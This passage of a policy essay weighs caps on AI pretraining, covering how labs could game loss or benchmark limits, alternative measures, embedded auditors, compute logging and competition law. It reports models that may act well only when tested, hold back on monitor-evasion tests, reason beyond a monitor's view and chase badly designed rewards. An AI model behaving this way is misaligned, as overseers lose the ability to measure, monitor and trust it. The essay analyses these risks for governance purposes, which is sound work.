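Kaplan also warns that labs could game the measure. Under a limit, a lab would gain by making its model look worse than it is, the opposite of its incentive in a launch table. It could leave code out of pretraining, do badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. It could also end the official pretraining just short of the limit and continue it under another name. OpenAI acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between the phases of training. The reported loss wouldn't reveal either trick, so an auditor would have to follow the whole training process.

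A lab that obeyed the limit might still turn to reinforcement learning to get more out of the pretraining it was allowed, which could make its models less safe. If a task has a badly designed reward, reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the job. Kaplan also cites figures from Anthropic's recent system cards, as IT之家 reports. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with more pretraining did better. If that pattern is real, a limit on pretraining would keep labs using the kind of model that behaves worse.

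Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, since they differ in more than size. Kaplan also says that the larger models are more aware of being tested, so part of their advantage may be good behaviour that appears only during tests.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another problem that Kaplan raises, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. If they saved these up, capability might jump when the limit rose. The limit would then have given safety researchers more time but made the later change more abrupt. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the researchers got done in the meantime.

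Pachocki's strongest argument is about monitoring. Kaplan agrees that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it where a monitor could read it. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks monitors can track specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a test environment, if labs make the monitors more capable as the models grow. That may be true, but it is a hope about future monitors. Limiting pretraining makes sense if the main fear is a model whose thinking nobody can read, but Kaplan is right that loss is the wrong measure if the main fear is how much a model can do.

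### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, with auditors inside the labs to check them. Each has weaknesses of its own.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A capability score after all training, such as the ECI | Includes gains from reinforcement learning | Uncertain by about 3 points either way for a leading model, and available only once the model exists |
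| Tests of whether a model can evade monitors | Measures one of the feared abilities directly | A model may recognise the test and hold back |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Could give early warning of self-improvement | Labs have no standard method, and staff estimates are unreliable |
| A delay before using a new model to build the next one | Slows the feedback from one model to its successor | The lab decides which work the delay covers |

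Anthropic has already adopted a version of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. At 13.6 AECI points a year, the frontier moves about half a point in 14 days and 2 to 3 points in 60 to 90 days. The rule would slow progress by less than that, because researchers would keep working with the previous model.

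Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. This is a fair complaint, since some work, such as building better tools for finding faults in a training run, helps with both. A reviewer who could see the requests that staff send to the new model could at least check the clear cases.

Labs could still game a limit if it were set on the ECI instead of on loss. A lab could train its model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or make little effort to bring out its best performance. Using several measures helps because a lab would have to fake all of them consistently, and because some failures of one measure show up in another. For example, a model with a low loss and a suspiciously poor capability score would be worth investigating.

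### A test that every lab could take

Comparing labs on loss would require giving them the same text and reporting the results in bits per byte. One comparison between OpenAI and Microsoft used OpenAI's code, but a permanent test shouldn't belong to a company it ranks. It should also cover more than code. Separate results for code, scientific writing and ordinary prose would be more informative than one total, because a model that predicts one kind of text very well may be unremarkable at another, and very common strings can dominate an average.

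A neutral organisation could keep the text and supervise a run on each lab's own computers. The lab would have to reveal only the total loss on the file, not its model or tokenizer. As the text aged, the organisation could replace it and run some older models on both versions to link the results. Leaks would be less of a problem than they are for public benchmarks, because memorising the text would push a model towards the limit. Deliberate underperformance by labs would be more of a problem.

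Labs could start without sharing their measures, because each can already use its own test to measure the change from one of its models to the next. A company could promise, for example, not to train a model whose loss is more than a set amount below its current model's until it met the agreed milestone. But this promise would restrict leading and trailing labs alike, and a lab that was behind might refuse to stay there.

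### Auditors inside the labs

Outsiders can't check a claim about an unreleased model unless someone they trust has seen it. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how far this kind of outside review can go now. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information.

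McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Checking that a model is within a limit requires much less disclosure than METR's report did. An auditor could confirm it without publishing the exact figure or explaining how the lab achieved it. The public would then have to trust the auditor, which is easier if several auditors from different organisations check the same number. Anthropic has said that its embedded evaluators will come from more than one organisation.

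Auditors can also inspect computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job that runs on its chips, recording how much computing power it used and the kind of work. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the totals. In the paper's example, pacing cuts the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%.

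Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to disguise research as other work. They think further safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means six percentage points, auditors could easily tell 66% from 20%, but they might miss an increase from 20% to 25%. The method also wouldn't detect algorithms that get more from the same chips, which is one reason to check loss as well.

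### Competition law

Competition law targets agreements between rivals on how fast to improve their products. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty mentions agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers' agreement held back a technology that protected the public, whereas the labs would say that theirs protects the public by slowing development.

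A good purpose may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal, at least in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A shared safety standard is easier to defend than a ban on price competition, especially if it leaves each lab free to choose its own methods. A common ceiling on capability is much harder to defend than a shared safety standard.

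OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each published their loss figures, which is safer than sending them privately to a rival because customers and regulators can see them too. Figures for old models such as o3 reveal little about anyone's plans, but the loss of a model still in training is far more sensitive because it gives rivals an idea of what they will compete with in a few months. An independent auditor could collect those figures and report only whether each lab had kept to the limit. Labs should not exchange launch dates or prices, because nobody needs them to judge whether a model is safe.

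Governments could remove much of the risk. Sam Altman points out that labs have already agreed, under what he calls the White House Accords, to establish standards for safety, but a promise to set standards doesn't exempt a particular agreement from the law. The US Defense Production Act offers a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. A limit written into law would be safer still, because the labs would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves. Amodei's waiting period would become such a limit if Congress granted his request.
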